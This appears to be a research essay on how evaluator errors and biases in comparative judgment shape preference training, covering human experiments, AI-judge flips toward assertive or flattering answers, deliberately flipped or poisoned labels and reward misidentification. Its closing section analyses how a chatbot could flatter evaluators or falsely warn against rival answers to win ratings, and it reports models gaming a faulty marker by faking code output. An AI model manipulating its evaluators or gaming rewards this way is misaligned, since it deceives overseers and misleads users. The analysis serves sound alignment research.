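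Some schools replace marking with comparative judgment. Teachers pick the better piece of work in each of a series of pairs, and a statistical model like Bradley-Terry turns the picks into a scale. Alastair Pollitt, who developed an adaptive version of the method, reported in 2012 that it was extremely reliable, often more so than ordinary marking. A 2019 meta-analysis of 49 such assessments, by San Verhavert and colleagues, found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

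Reliability here means the share of variance in the estimated scores that isn't measurement error. Adaptive pairing saves effort by matching pieces of work that seem close in quality, since teachers learn little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one. Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, used simulations to show that this can inflate the reliability figure, making even random choices appear informative.

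Suppose eight essays are equally good and the judges decide by tossing coins. The first round produces four winners and four losers. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the only comparisons between the two groups are the four from the first round, all of which the winners won. The model will therefore place the winners far above the losers, however many rounds follow. Real systems mix the groups more, but early luck can still spread out the scores, which raises the reported reliability. Random pairing avoids the problem. A second set of judges can also repeat the whole exercise to check whether the two scales agree.

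Developers who collect comparisons adaptively, to spend their budget on close pairs, run the same risk.

### Preferences that reverse side by side

The strongest evidence that comparison changes what people value comes from experiments in which some people judge two options together while others judge only one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, and 112 students what salary they would offer two programmers who knew a computer language called KY. Hsee (1998) ran a similar experiment with sets of dinnerware.

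| Option 1 | Option 2 | Valued more separately | Valued more together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with 10,000 entries, like new | Dictionary with 20,000 entries and a torn cover | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Programmer with a grade average of 4.9 who has written 10 KY programs | Programmer with a grade average of 3.0 who has written 70 | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| 24 intact pieces of dinnerware | The same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones | Option 1 | Option 2 |

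Differences in severity can't produce this pattern. A stingy student would offer less for either dictionary, and students received their questionnaires at random, so neither dictionary should have been rated by more of the stingy ones. Hsee's explanation is that some features are easier to judge on their own than others. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who saw one dictionary therefore relied on the cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries.

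He checked this explanation by asking the students who had seen only one programmer whether they knew how good the grades and experience were. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. He also reports making such reversals appear or disappear by changing how easy the features were to judge.

The evidence was weak (p-values of about 0.1) for a difference between the two dictionaries' prices when they were judged separately, and for a difference between the salaries offered to the two programmers when students saw both. But the change between separate and joint judgment was highly significant in both experiments.

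This resembles the earlier example of the rater who shifted weight from accuracy to formatting and so changed her mind about which answer was better. Here, the way the researcher asks the question changes the weights, even without fatigue or drift.

### Injuries and frauds

Reversals also occur between different kinds of case. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 114 people set punitive damages for a company whose faulty safety cap had led to a child's injury, for a company that had committed fraud, or for both. These were the median awards.

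| Case | Judged alone | Judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Injured child | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Business fraud | $5 million | $0.5 million |

Of the people who judged both cases, 75% awarded more for the injury. One possible reason for the reversal is that participants knew the victims had already received compensation of $500,000 for the injury and $10 million for the fraud. Jurors who saw only the fraud may have started from the larger figure.

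*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) removed that difference by setting the compensation at $500,000 in every case. The 1,035 participants judged cases from three pairs, each with one physical injury and one financial loss. Averaged over the three pairs, the median award for an injury was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial loss. Awards for the financial losses didn't change significantly. Punishment ratings shifted in a similar way, so the effect isn't limited to dollar awards.

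They attribute this to people judging a case against others of its kind. Most people asked separately about an eagle and a cabin would say the eagle is large and the cabin is small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Similarly, a serious fraud seems outrageous compared with other frauds, and seems less serious only when compared with a case involving an injured child.

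This kind of reversal may be less common in chatbot training, where evaluators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. In earlier research that Kahneman and colleagues summarise, people either chose between a public health problem and an environmental one or said how much they would pay to help with each. The health problem was chosen 66% of the time, but among people who would pay different amounts for the two, only 41% would pay more for the health problem. When both problems were of the same kind, choices and payments mostly agreed. But Hsee found a reversal with two music dictionaries, which are also the same kind of thing, so a shared category doesn't rule it out.

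### Which judgment is better?

Comparing the dinnerware sets clearly gave the better answer, because the larger set contained everything in the smaller one. Valuing the smaller set more was a mistake, and comparing the two corrected it. There is no equally simple way to decide how much a company should pay for injuring a child.

Sunstein and colleagues think that judgments made in isolation are often worse, because people would reject the overall pattern of their judgments if they could see it. But comparing may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to compare. Someone who reads two chatbot answers side by side might reward a slightly warmer tone that the user, who reads only one, wouldn't notice.

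That objection is strongest for qualities that matter only because users notice them. If two answers recommend different doses of a drug, a user who reads only one may not suspect a mistake. An evaluator who reads both knows that at least one is wrong or incomplete and can check, so comparing them can reveal an important problem that the user would have missed.

In *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, the legal scholar Mark Kelman accepts that judgments depend on context but denies that this makes them irrational. He discusses how people reacted to everyday troubles after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. A parent whose child had cheated at school might have dismissed the cheating as trivial compared with the attacks. Kelman regards this as a loss of normal feeling and thinks the parent's usual, narrower reaction is healthier. In his view, a judgment isn't necessarily wrong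 because it changes when people see a wider range of cases.

In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) reply that they claim only that most people would usually have more confidence in judgments made with more in view. They say they never called the narrower judgments irrational and don't think a wider view is always better, so the two sides disagree much less than the exchange first suggests. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) still treats it as an open question whether either way of judging is reliable.

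The choice of comparison also matters. In their original article, Sunstein and colleagues advise against just showing juries other cases, partly because someone could easily pick cases that push the award up or down. Someone who chooses which chatbot answers to pair could influence an evaluator in the same way.

### AI judges and confident answers

In 2023, an early study of scoring and comparing in AI training by Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover reported that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time, for both people and AI judges. Tied ratings probably account for some of this disagreement. In the examples they examined, human annotators tended to rate denser answers more highly but to prefer the more accurate answer when they compared two, so comparing seems to have helped in those cases.

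Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that comparing answers directly can also do harm. They recorded which answer an AI judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. On average, the judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, and 9% when it scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7.

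They also tested answers of equal quality. Each prompt asked a question and gave three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs, so that a program could check whether an answer followed them. The judge assessed only how well the answers followed the instructions. The table shows the flips on MT-Bench and the ties between answers that followed every instruction.

| Judge | Flips from scores | Flips from comparisons | Ties from scores | Ties from comparisons |
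|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The larger models did no better than the smaller ones overall. Assertiveness, elaborate wording and flattery each flipped about 35% of the comparisons.

A preference for assertive answers is an output-specific bias, so it doesn't cancel in a direct comparison. These results suggest that comparing even makes the bias stronger. Hsee's explanation fits well, because an evaluator can easily tell from one answer whether it has three paragraphs, but can't so easily judge how assertive it is without another answer for contrast. When both answers have followed the instructions, tone may also be the most obvious difference left.

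If that is right, the better method depends on the task. Scoring should work well when an evaluator can check the important quality in a single answer, while comparing should help when that quality is hard to judge alone, as the number of dictionary entries was. The quality of advice can't be checked as easily as a paragraph count, which might explain why direct comparisons produced much more consistent pairs than separate scores did in the earlier experiment with advice on personal situations.

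Tripathi and colleagues say that they measured changes in the judges' behaviour rather than their accuracy, so the 35% figure isn't an error rate. Some of the rewritten answers may have been better, since a clearer or more courteous answer can be more useful even when the facts are the same. A neutral rewrite would have shown how many preferences flip simply because a capable model has polished the losing answer.

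Their judges were also models from 2024 that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. Newer judges often reason before choosing, which might help them stick to the instructions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### How much of the difference comes from ties?

Scores may have seemed robust partly because the judges gave so many ties. Suppose an answer deserves 5.0 and its rival deserves 5.2, but rewriting the first in an assertive tone makes it seem 0.4 points better. A judge who compares them directly will then prefer the first, by 5.4 to 5.2. A judge who must give whole numbers will score both answers 5 before and after the rewrite, so the same bias won't show up in the scores.

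With whole-number scores, the losing answer starts at least one point behind and must finish at least one point ahead to flip the preference, so its score must rise by at least two points if the other answer's score stays the same. In a direct comparison, a tiny change may be enough. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so the results needn't be whole numbers. But exact ties in 85% to 93% of cases suggest that they rounded the scores at some stage.

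Ties also limited how much bias the scores could show when the answers were equally good. Llama 3.2 3B gave different scores to only 15.4% of those pairs, so the assertive answer could have won at most 15.4% of them. The same model picked a winner in 97.6% of its comparisons, so the bias had far more chances to appear. A fairer test would measure how often the assertive answer won under each method, counting only pairs without a tie.

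On these pairs, though, a tie was the correct verdict, because both answers followed every instruction and the judge was assessing only that. The comparing judges also had that option in their prompt, but they rarely chose it.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the scores were more robust. The researchers took answers that broke one, two or all three of the instructions, made them more assertive, and paired each with an answer that followed all three. In direct comparisons, the two larger judges became much less accurate, particularly when the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions. Their accuracy hardly changed when they scored the answers separately. Ties can't explain this, because a judge was counted as right only if it gave the better answer a higher score.

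So ties probably explain some but not all of the difference on MT-Bench. It is unclear how much they explain, because the researchers measured ties only on the pairs with a known correct answer.

In training, picking a winner for its tone does more damage than declaring a tie, which usually just wastes a judgment. If assertive answers won 75% of comparisons against equally good rivals, the reward model would learn a bonus of 1.1 logits for assertiveness, enough to outweigh a real advantage of 1 logit. But a judge who gives nearly everything the same score will also miss real improvements, as the judge in *QUEST* did.

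In a further experiment, Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons and much less in the one based on scores. The score-based ranking was hard to manipulate, but it doesn't seem to have been very accurate to begin with, because its three lowest-ranked models included GPT-4, which was among the strongest of the six.

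### Asking the same judge again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how consistent such comparisons are. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each and scored every answer separately 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict.

Flip rates varied widely around the average. About a third of the pairs always got the same verdict, while 28% had a flip rate above 20%. One pair reached 56%, which is possible only because the judges could also answer "tie". These comparisons therefore weren't strictly forced choices, though they are often described that way.

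Yagubyan argues that comparing answers exaggerates very small differences between them. The judges picked winners even though the average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Neither model's answers scored significantly higher overall.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The significance test was for an overall difference between the models across all 29 questions. If each model wrote the better answer to about half of them, there would be no overall difference even if every individual winner were clear. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so with 50 scores per answer, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1. The observed gaps were two to four times that size, so some of the winners may have been better by a margin too small to show up reliably in a single score. The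 average scores, 9.3 and 9.4, were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for a larger gap.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces random flips. On average, 11 comparisons were enough for the majority to match the verdict from all 50 trials 95% of the time. Removing random sampling from the judges' output cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

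But when Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges also disagreed about 7 of the 29 pairs. A developer who repeated one judge's comparisons with one set of instructions would become more certain of verdicts that different wording or a different judge could overturn.

### Order and cycles

Judges may also favour an answer because of where it appears. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer in 21 of 29 pairs, but this result is hard to interpret. If "first" refers to position, a judge that always preferred the same answer would appear inconsistent about half the time, because the study shuffled the order of the answers between trials. If it refers to the answer labelled A, GPT-4o-mini may have been favouring its own work, since it wrote all of those answers. Yagubyan acknowledges this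 possibility. Anand's finding that AI judges favoured whichever answer came first is clearer evidence of an order effect.

Developers can deal with a constant order effect fairly easily. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 logits and the judge adds 1 logit to whichever answer comes first. If A always comes second, it wins 38% of the time. If each answer comes first half the time, A wins 60% of the time, compared with 62% with an unbiased judge. Alternating the order turns a bias that could reverse the preference into something close to random error. Tripathi and colleagues had their judges compare each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a simple preference for the first answer shouldn't explain the effect of tone.

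The experiments also tested for cycles, where a judge's picks fit no consistent order. On the UltraFeedback dataset, cycles appeared in 10.8% of cases for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for the 70-billion version.

These figures don't prove that the models had circular preferences, since random errors would produce cycles too. Suppose a judge has a consistent order, A, B, C, but flips each pick with probability e. A cycle appears if only the comparison of A with C flips, or if the other two flip and that one doesn't. The chance of one or the other is

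(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

At Yagubyan's average flip rate of 13.6%, random errors would produce cycles about 12% of the time, slightly more often than Tripathi and colleagues found. If random errors are the cause, repeating the comparisons should remove most of the cycles.

A third answer can also change how a judge orders the other two. Tripathi and colleagues had the same two Llama models rank three answers at a time, then replaced one answer and had the models rank them again. When the replaced answer came last in the list, the other two swapped places in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When it came first, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. Random error may account for some of these swaps, but it shouldn't depend on which answer was replaced. The judges seem to have rated later answers differently depending on what came before them, much as jurors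 judged a fraud differently after reading about an injured child.

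## Training experiments with errors added on purpose

The experiments on scoring and comparing stopped at the evaluators' verdicts. Other researchers take judgments that they treat as correct, change some of them, train a model on the result and measure what it has learned. They know exactly which errors they added, whereas nobody knows exactly which judgments real evaluators get wrong. However, the added errors may be simpler than real ones.

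### Simulated teachers with faults

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) ran an early set of these experiments on simulated robots that walked, pressed a button or swept an object into place. A program replaced the human evaluator and compared short stretches of behaviour using the true reward, so without any fault it always picked the better stretch. The researchers then gave it one fault at a time.

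| Teacher | Fault | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Picks the wrong stretch 10% of the time | Random error |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs | Random error |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a stretch | Output-specific bias |
| Equal | Declares a tie when two stretches are close | Missing information |
| Skip | Won't judge a pair if both stretches are poor | Missing information |

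Both learning algorithms did fairly well with a faultless teacher and with teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs. When training a four-legged robot to walk, they did even better with ties and skips than with a perfect pick on every pair. But they often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers, and label smoothing didn't help. This suggests that a wrong pick does more damage than a missing one.

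None of the teachers was harsh or lenient. Severity would have made no difference to most of them, because they compared stretches of equal length. The skipping teacher would have skipped more pairs if it were harsher, because it uses a pass mark.

### Uniform random flips

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) randomly flipped some of the feedback used to train simulated robot arms. Each robot could already do its task in several ways, and the training was meant to steer it towards one of them. In one task, the preferred route past some obstacles was on the left. The researchers paired every good run with every bad one and reversed the preference in 0%, 20% or 30% of the pairs, chosen at random. Before this training, the robot took the preferred route about 20% of the time.

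| Training method | Preferred route, no flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| CPO | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| IPO | 63% | 47% | 58% |
| SimPO | 43% | 9% | 21% |

The last three methods are variants of DPO. The flips hardly affected CPO, but with 20% of the pairs flipped, the SimPO robot completed the task in only 10% of its attempts, so it had mostly lost the skill instead of learning to prefer another route. IPO and SimPO both did better with 30% of the pairs flipped than with 20%. More errors can't explain that, so the results must vary a lot between training runs.

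RoDiF lets training disregard a set share of the pairs. On this task, the researchers chose that share according to the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't know. The way they built the pairs also helped every method, because each good run appeared in many pairs and still won about 70% of its comparisons when 30% were inverted. A chatbot answer may appear in only one comparison, and then no other comparison directly contradicts a flip.

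### Random labels and one-step shifts

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, where raters compare two answers on a seven-level scale, with three degrees of preference for each answer and a tie in the middle. In some runs, the researchers replaced labels with random ones, and in others they moved labels one level up or down with equal probability. The table shows the average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

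| Share of labels changed | Random labels | Labels moved one level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

A random label reverses a clear preference three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels with random ones reverses only about 21% of those preferences. This lowered the reward model's accuracy by 8.6 points. Moving a label by one level never reverses a preference. At worst, it turns "slightly better" into a tie or a tie into "slightly better", which probably explains why even moving every label did no clear harm.

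These shifts moved each label in a random direction, so the errors favored neither direction overall, although Afsharrad and colleagues call the shifts systematic. The shifts also aren't severity, because the researchers changed the rated difference between two answers, not the answers' scores.

A brief search found no training experiment that adds pure severity. Such an experiment would test almost nothing with direct pairs, because a harsher evaluator who makes the same picks produces the same training data. It would be more useful with pairs constructed from separate scores. Researchers could take scores from several raters, subtract two points from one rater's scores, rebuild the pairs and train again.

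### Errors on close pairs

Real evaluators probably make more mistakes when two answers are similar, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward models on labels drawn from this formula. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from those an error-free evaluator would give. The mathematical trend the researchers had found with clean labels still held, but fitted slightly less well. Their theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears.

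A third of the labels could be wrong with so little effect because these errors match what the formula expects. With enough comparisons, the frequency of the errors shows how far apart two answers are in quality. The robots in B-Pref had far fewer comparisons, which may be why the stochastic teacher hurt their performance more.

Errors on close pairs may also matter less for the answers a chatbot eventually writes. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models on which of two preferences was stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, their method uses the learned gap between C and D as a minimum for the gap between A and B. They tried it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with UltraFeedback data and compared two ways of choosing which preferences to pair.

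When every preference had equal weight, the model predicted the winner of test pairs about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest baseline. The gain came from the close pairs, and the model got fewer of the clear ones right. When stronger preferences appeared more often, the model was less accurate but wrote better answers. A developer who cares mainly about the answers therefore has more reason to worry about a flip on a clear pair than a flip on a close pair. This holds only if the flips on close pairs have no common direction. If evaluators always choose the longer answer in close pairs, the model can still learn to prefer length.

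### Flips that depend on content

Error rates can be uneven without biasing what a model prefers. Suppose a rater errs 30% of the time when the better answer comes first and 10% of the time when it comes second. If each order is equally common, the effect on training is the same as a uniform error rate of 20%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this. Error rates that depend on what the answers contain are more dangerous.

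Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, created errors of this kind. They used a small formula to score each pair on features such as the length of the answers and how predictable their wording was, then flipped the preference in every pair that scored above a threshold. At an overall rate of 20%, one fifth of the pairs were always wrong and the rest were always right. The formula used the average length and the size of the difference in length, but not which answer was longer, so the errors reversed the preference on certain kinds of pair without favouring long answers.

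The researchers then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with ordinary DPO and tested it on clean pairs. I calculated the columns headed "if it learned the flips" by assuming that the model keeps its clean accuracy on most pairs but reverses its choices on the kinds of pair that the researchers flipped.

| Share flipped | HH_Golden accuracy | If it learned the flips | UltraFeedback accuracy | If it learned the flips |
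|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | – | 68.2% | – |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 53.6% |

The actual figures are all within five points of the calculated ones, so the model may well have learned the reversed preferences as faithfully as the correct ones. The match doesn't prove this, because random flips can also lower accuracy when data is limited, and the experiment had no run with random flips at the same rates.

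The quality of the model's writing declined even more on HH_Golden. An AI judge preferred its answers to the ones it gave before preference training 87% of the time with clean data, but only 34% when 10% of the pairs were flipped. On UltraFeedback, this win rate fell from 67% to 56% as the share of flipped pairs rose to 20%, then recovered to about 64% at 40%. The formula may have selected different kinds of pair at each rate, some of them less important for writing.

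The robust version of DPO that assumes a uniform flip rate helped when few labels were flipped. On HH_Golden, it raised accuracy from 93.5% to 96.7% with 10% of labels flipped, but lowered it from 58.6% to 56.8% with 40% flipped. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. If the estimate is above one half, training can push the model towards the answer that the label rejects. FA-DPO kept accuracy at 98.8% with 40% flipped. It also helped larger models. On UltraFeedback with 40% flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 78.9%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO.

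These tests favour FA-DPO because the model that detected the flips had the same mathematical form as the formula that created them, and both used length. Real evaluators' mistakes may depend on something the detector doesn't measure.

### A consistent preference for length or harm

An evaluator who always favours one feature can teach the model to produce more of it. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback data in which 30% or 50% of the labels favoured the longer answer, choosing pairs with very large differences in length. They measured the average length of the trained model's answers in tokens (words or parts of words) and had GPT-4 compare those answers with ones from the model before preference training.

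| Training method | Length, 30% biased | Length, 50% biased | Win rate, 30% biased | Win rate, 50% biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 407 | 418 | 36% | 35% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 366 | 361 | 34% | 29% |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 450 | 472 | 57% | 58% |
| CNRPO | 363 | 352 | 49% | 46% |

Increasing the bias in the labels made ordinary DPO's answers only 3% longer. This is weak evidence because the test used only 150 prompts and compared two levels of bias rather than biased data with clean data.

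The correction for random flips produced the longest answers at both levels. It treats part of the disagreement in the data as noise and strengthens the remaining preferences to compensate, which can also strengthen an output-specific bias. For example, if a bias makes longer answers win 60% of comparisons, a correction that assumes a 20% flip rate raises this to 67%.

GPT-4 also gave those long answers the highest win rate. They may have been better, or GPT-4 may have had the same bias toward length that the researchers had put into the labels. Using another AI judge to check whether training went wrong doesn't work well if that judge has the same bias.

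CNRPO, the researchers' own method, first trains a model to show the bias on demand, then trains the final model away from that behaviour. It needs example data in which the bias is already known. It kept answers shorter and did best when the researchers flipped labels to favour harmful answers. With 5%, 10% and 15% of labels flipped, its answers scored 2.54, 2.72 and 2.94 for harmfulness, compared with 3.51, 3.64 and 3.67 for ordinary DPO. People who deliberately tamper with preference data can make their errors all favour the same kind of answer, so a few altered labels may do more harm than the same number of careless mistakes.

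### The same error rate with different effects

In theory, random flips should weaken a preference, while flips linked to content should redirect it, even when the error rate is the same. Suppose a fair evaluator picks the better answer 90% of the time, and the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. An experimenter then flips 20% of the picks, either at random or only in pairs where the shorter answer is better. In the second case, the flip rate is 40% on those pairs and zero on the rest.

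| Evaluator | Better answer wins when longer | Better answer wins when shorter | Learned value of quality | Learned value of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 90% | 2.20 logits | 0 |
| Random flips | 74% | 74% | 1.05 logits | 0 |
| Flips favouring length | 90% | 58% | 1.26 logits | 0.94 logits |

Random flips halve the weight the reward model gives quality but add no preference for length. Flips that favour length leave slightly more of that weight, but when two answers are equally good, the reward model predicts that the longer one will win 72% of the time. More data would make this estimate more precise.

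A brief search found no experiment that tests this directly on preference pairs. The closest was *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which used a program that marks answers right or wrong instead of an evaluator who compares them. Two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, were trained on sums with decimals using a close relative of GRPO. Each model wrote four answers per question. The researchers started with a perfect marking program and added one kind of error at a time.

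| Error added to the marking | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

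When "Certainly" earned a false reward, the models mostly put the word at the start of their answers and still did the arithmetic properly. When "python" did, they wrote something that looked like computer code and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

The overall error rate didn't predict which of these would happen. Training could collapse even if the program accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the models learned to produce more of the wrong answers it accepted. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while accepting them on both sides only stopped progress early, even though that made the error rate higher.

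Rejecting right answers in a certain format also taught the models to avoid that format. This did little lasting harm because the format had nothing to do with getting the sum right. So an error that depends on the output can change what a model prefers without making it worse at its task.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reaches similar conclusions but adds that random errors can also lower final performance under a fixed training budget and a KL penalty. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so the results may not carry over to judgments of tone or tact.

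### How many labels are wrong in real data?

Published estimates vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues applied Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that may be wrong, to five datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
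| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimates between 15% and 41.9% for open datasets. I would not treat any of these figures as the share of wrong labels. Cleanlab flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. It can flag an honest minority opinion, and it can miss a bias consistent enough for the model to learn. For example, it might find very few errors in a dataset labelled by an AI judge that always favoured long answers.

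The form of the data may also matter. Pan and colleagues' reward model scores each answer separately, so a good answer could look mislabelled if its label only records that it lost to a better one. This would affect datasets built from comparisons, such as HH-RLHF and SHP, more than those built from ratings.

Disagreement with a programmed reward isn't always error. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the programmed reward in 60% of cases on one dataset and 55% on another, both of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. Random picks would contradict it about half the time. If the 60% isn't a sampling accident, the labelers were consistently judging something else, perhaps how natural the movement looked. The researchers call the disagreement noise, which it is for anyone who wants the programmed reward, but the labelers may have been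 giving their real preferences.

Pan and colleagues' remedy also relies on agreement. It compares labels with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and drops a fixed percentage of the data, starting with the worst fit. When the researchers flipped labels in three of the datasets, the method had a lower average squared error than ordinary training, at 0.063 instead of 0.083 on HelpSteer, 0.107 instead of 0.120 on UltraFeedback and 0.057 instead of 0.089 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Chatbots benefited less. With the improved reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 0.727 to 0.745. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a pattern that resembles a real preference. If evaluators mislabel all the answers of one kind in the same way, the wrong labels agree with one another.

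### Learning the wrong feature from correct labels

A model can learn a bias even when its evaluators make no mistakes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 correct comparisons of simulated robots. The reward models picked the better of two runs they had not seen before more than 92% of the time, but robots trained on their rewards often failed.

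| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front in nearly all the runs in the data. Moving the spoon further in that direction therefore correlated with success, and the reward model learned to reward the direction instead of closeness to the mouth. During training, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and received a higher learned reward than it would have for feeding them.

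The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Fast movement was very weakly correlated with good runs in the data, so the reward model gave speed a small bonus. Suppose this bonus is 0.1 points per unit of speed and no run in the data exceeds a speed of 1. The bonus then adds at most 0.1 points, which hardly affects test accuracy. But if reinforcement learning finds a way to spin at a speed of 50, the bonus adds 5 points and can outweigh everything else in the reward. Removing the irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved this robot's performance.

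A chatbot may therefore favor long answers because its evaluators preferred accurate answers that happened to be longer, rather than because they liked length itself. Developers could check by asking the same evaluators to compare answers that differ only in length.

Errors in the labels made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues repeated the training with simulated evaluators like those in B-Pref, including one that flipped 10% of its picks at random. The robots' performance fell sharply, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high, so the usual accuracy test didn't reveal the problem. Even skipping pairs in which both runs were poor did harm, although it had sometimes helped in B-Pref. Random errors don't favour any feature by themselves, but they can make it harder for a reward model to distinguish the feature that matters from one that merely occurs alongside it.

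## Evaluators influenced by the model they judge

In the training experiments, researchers set the evaluators' errors before training began. Real evaluators read the model's responses before judging them, and those responses can influence their judgment. A chatbot that flatters or misleads its evaluator therefore partly determines its own ratings. Whether training encourages this behavior depends on which responses get higher ratings as a result.

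### Which influences training rewards

Suppose answer A is worth 6, answer B is worth 6.5, and something in A affects the evaluator. In a direct pair,

recorded gap = true gap + (A's effect on its own score − A's effect on B's score)

Anything in B that affects the evaluator counts the same way, but in the opposite direction. The table treats one point as equal to one logit.

| What A does to the evaluator | Effect on A's score | Effect on B's score | Recorded gap | Chance that A wins |
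|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Cheers her up, so she is generous to both | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Flatters her, so she thinks better of A | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Wrongly warns her against advice like B's | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Explains the subject, so she sees B's merits | 0 | +1 | −1.5 | 18% |

The good mood cancels, so training has no reason to produce more of it. Flattery that helps only the flattering answer turns a loss into a likely win. When A changes how the evaluator reads B, the effect can go either way. A false warning pays as well as flattery does, while a clear explanation can count against the answer that gave it. (An accurate warning about a mistake in B also lowers B's score, but that is the evaluator doing her job better.)

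Most real influences probably affect both scores, but unequally. If a compliment raises A's score by 1 point and B's by 0.7, training rewards only the 0.3-point difference.

The reward model later scores each answer on its own. If answers with false warnings won their comparisons, it will presumably score an answer higher just for containing one. The chatbot might then warn users against advice that nobody has given them.

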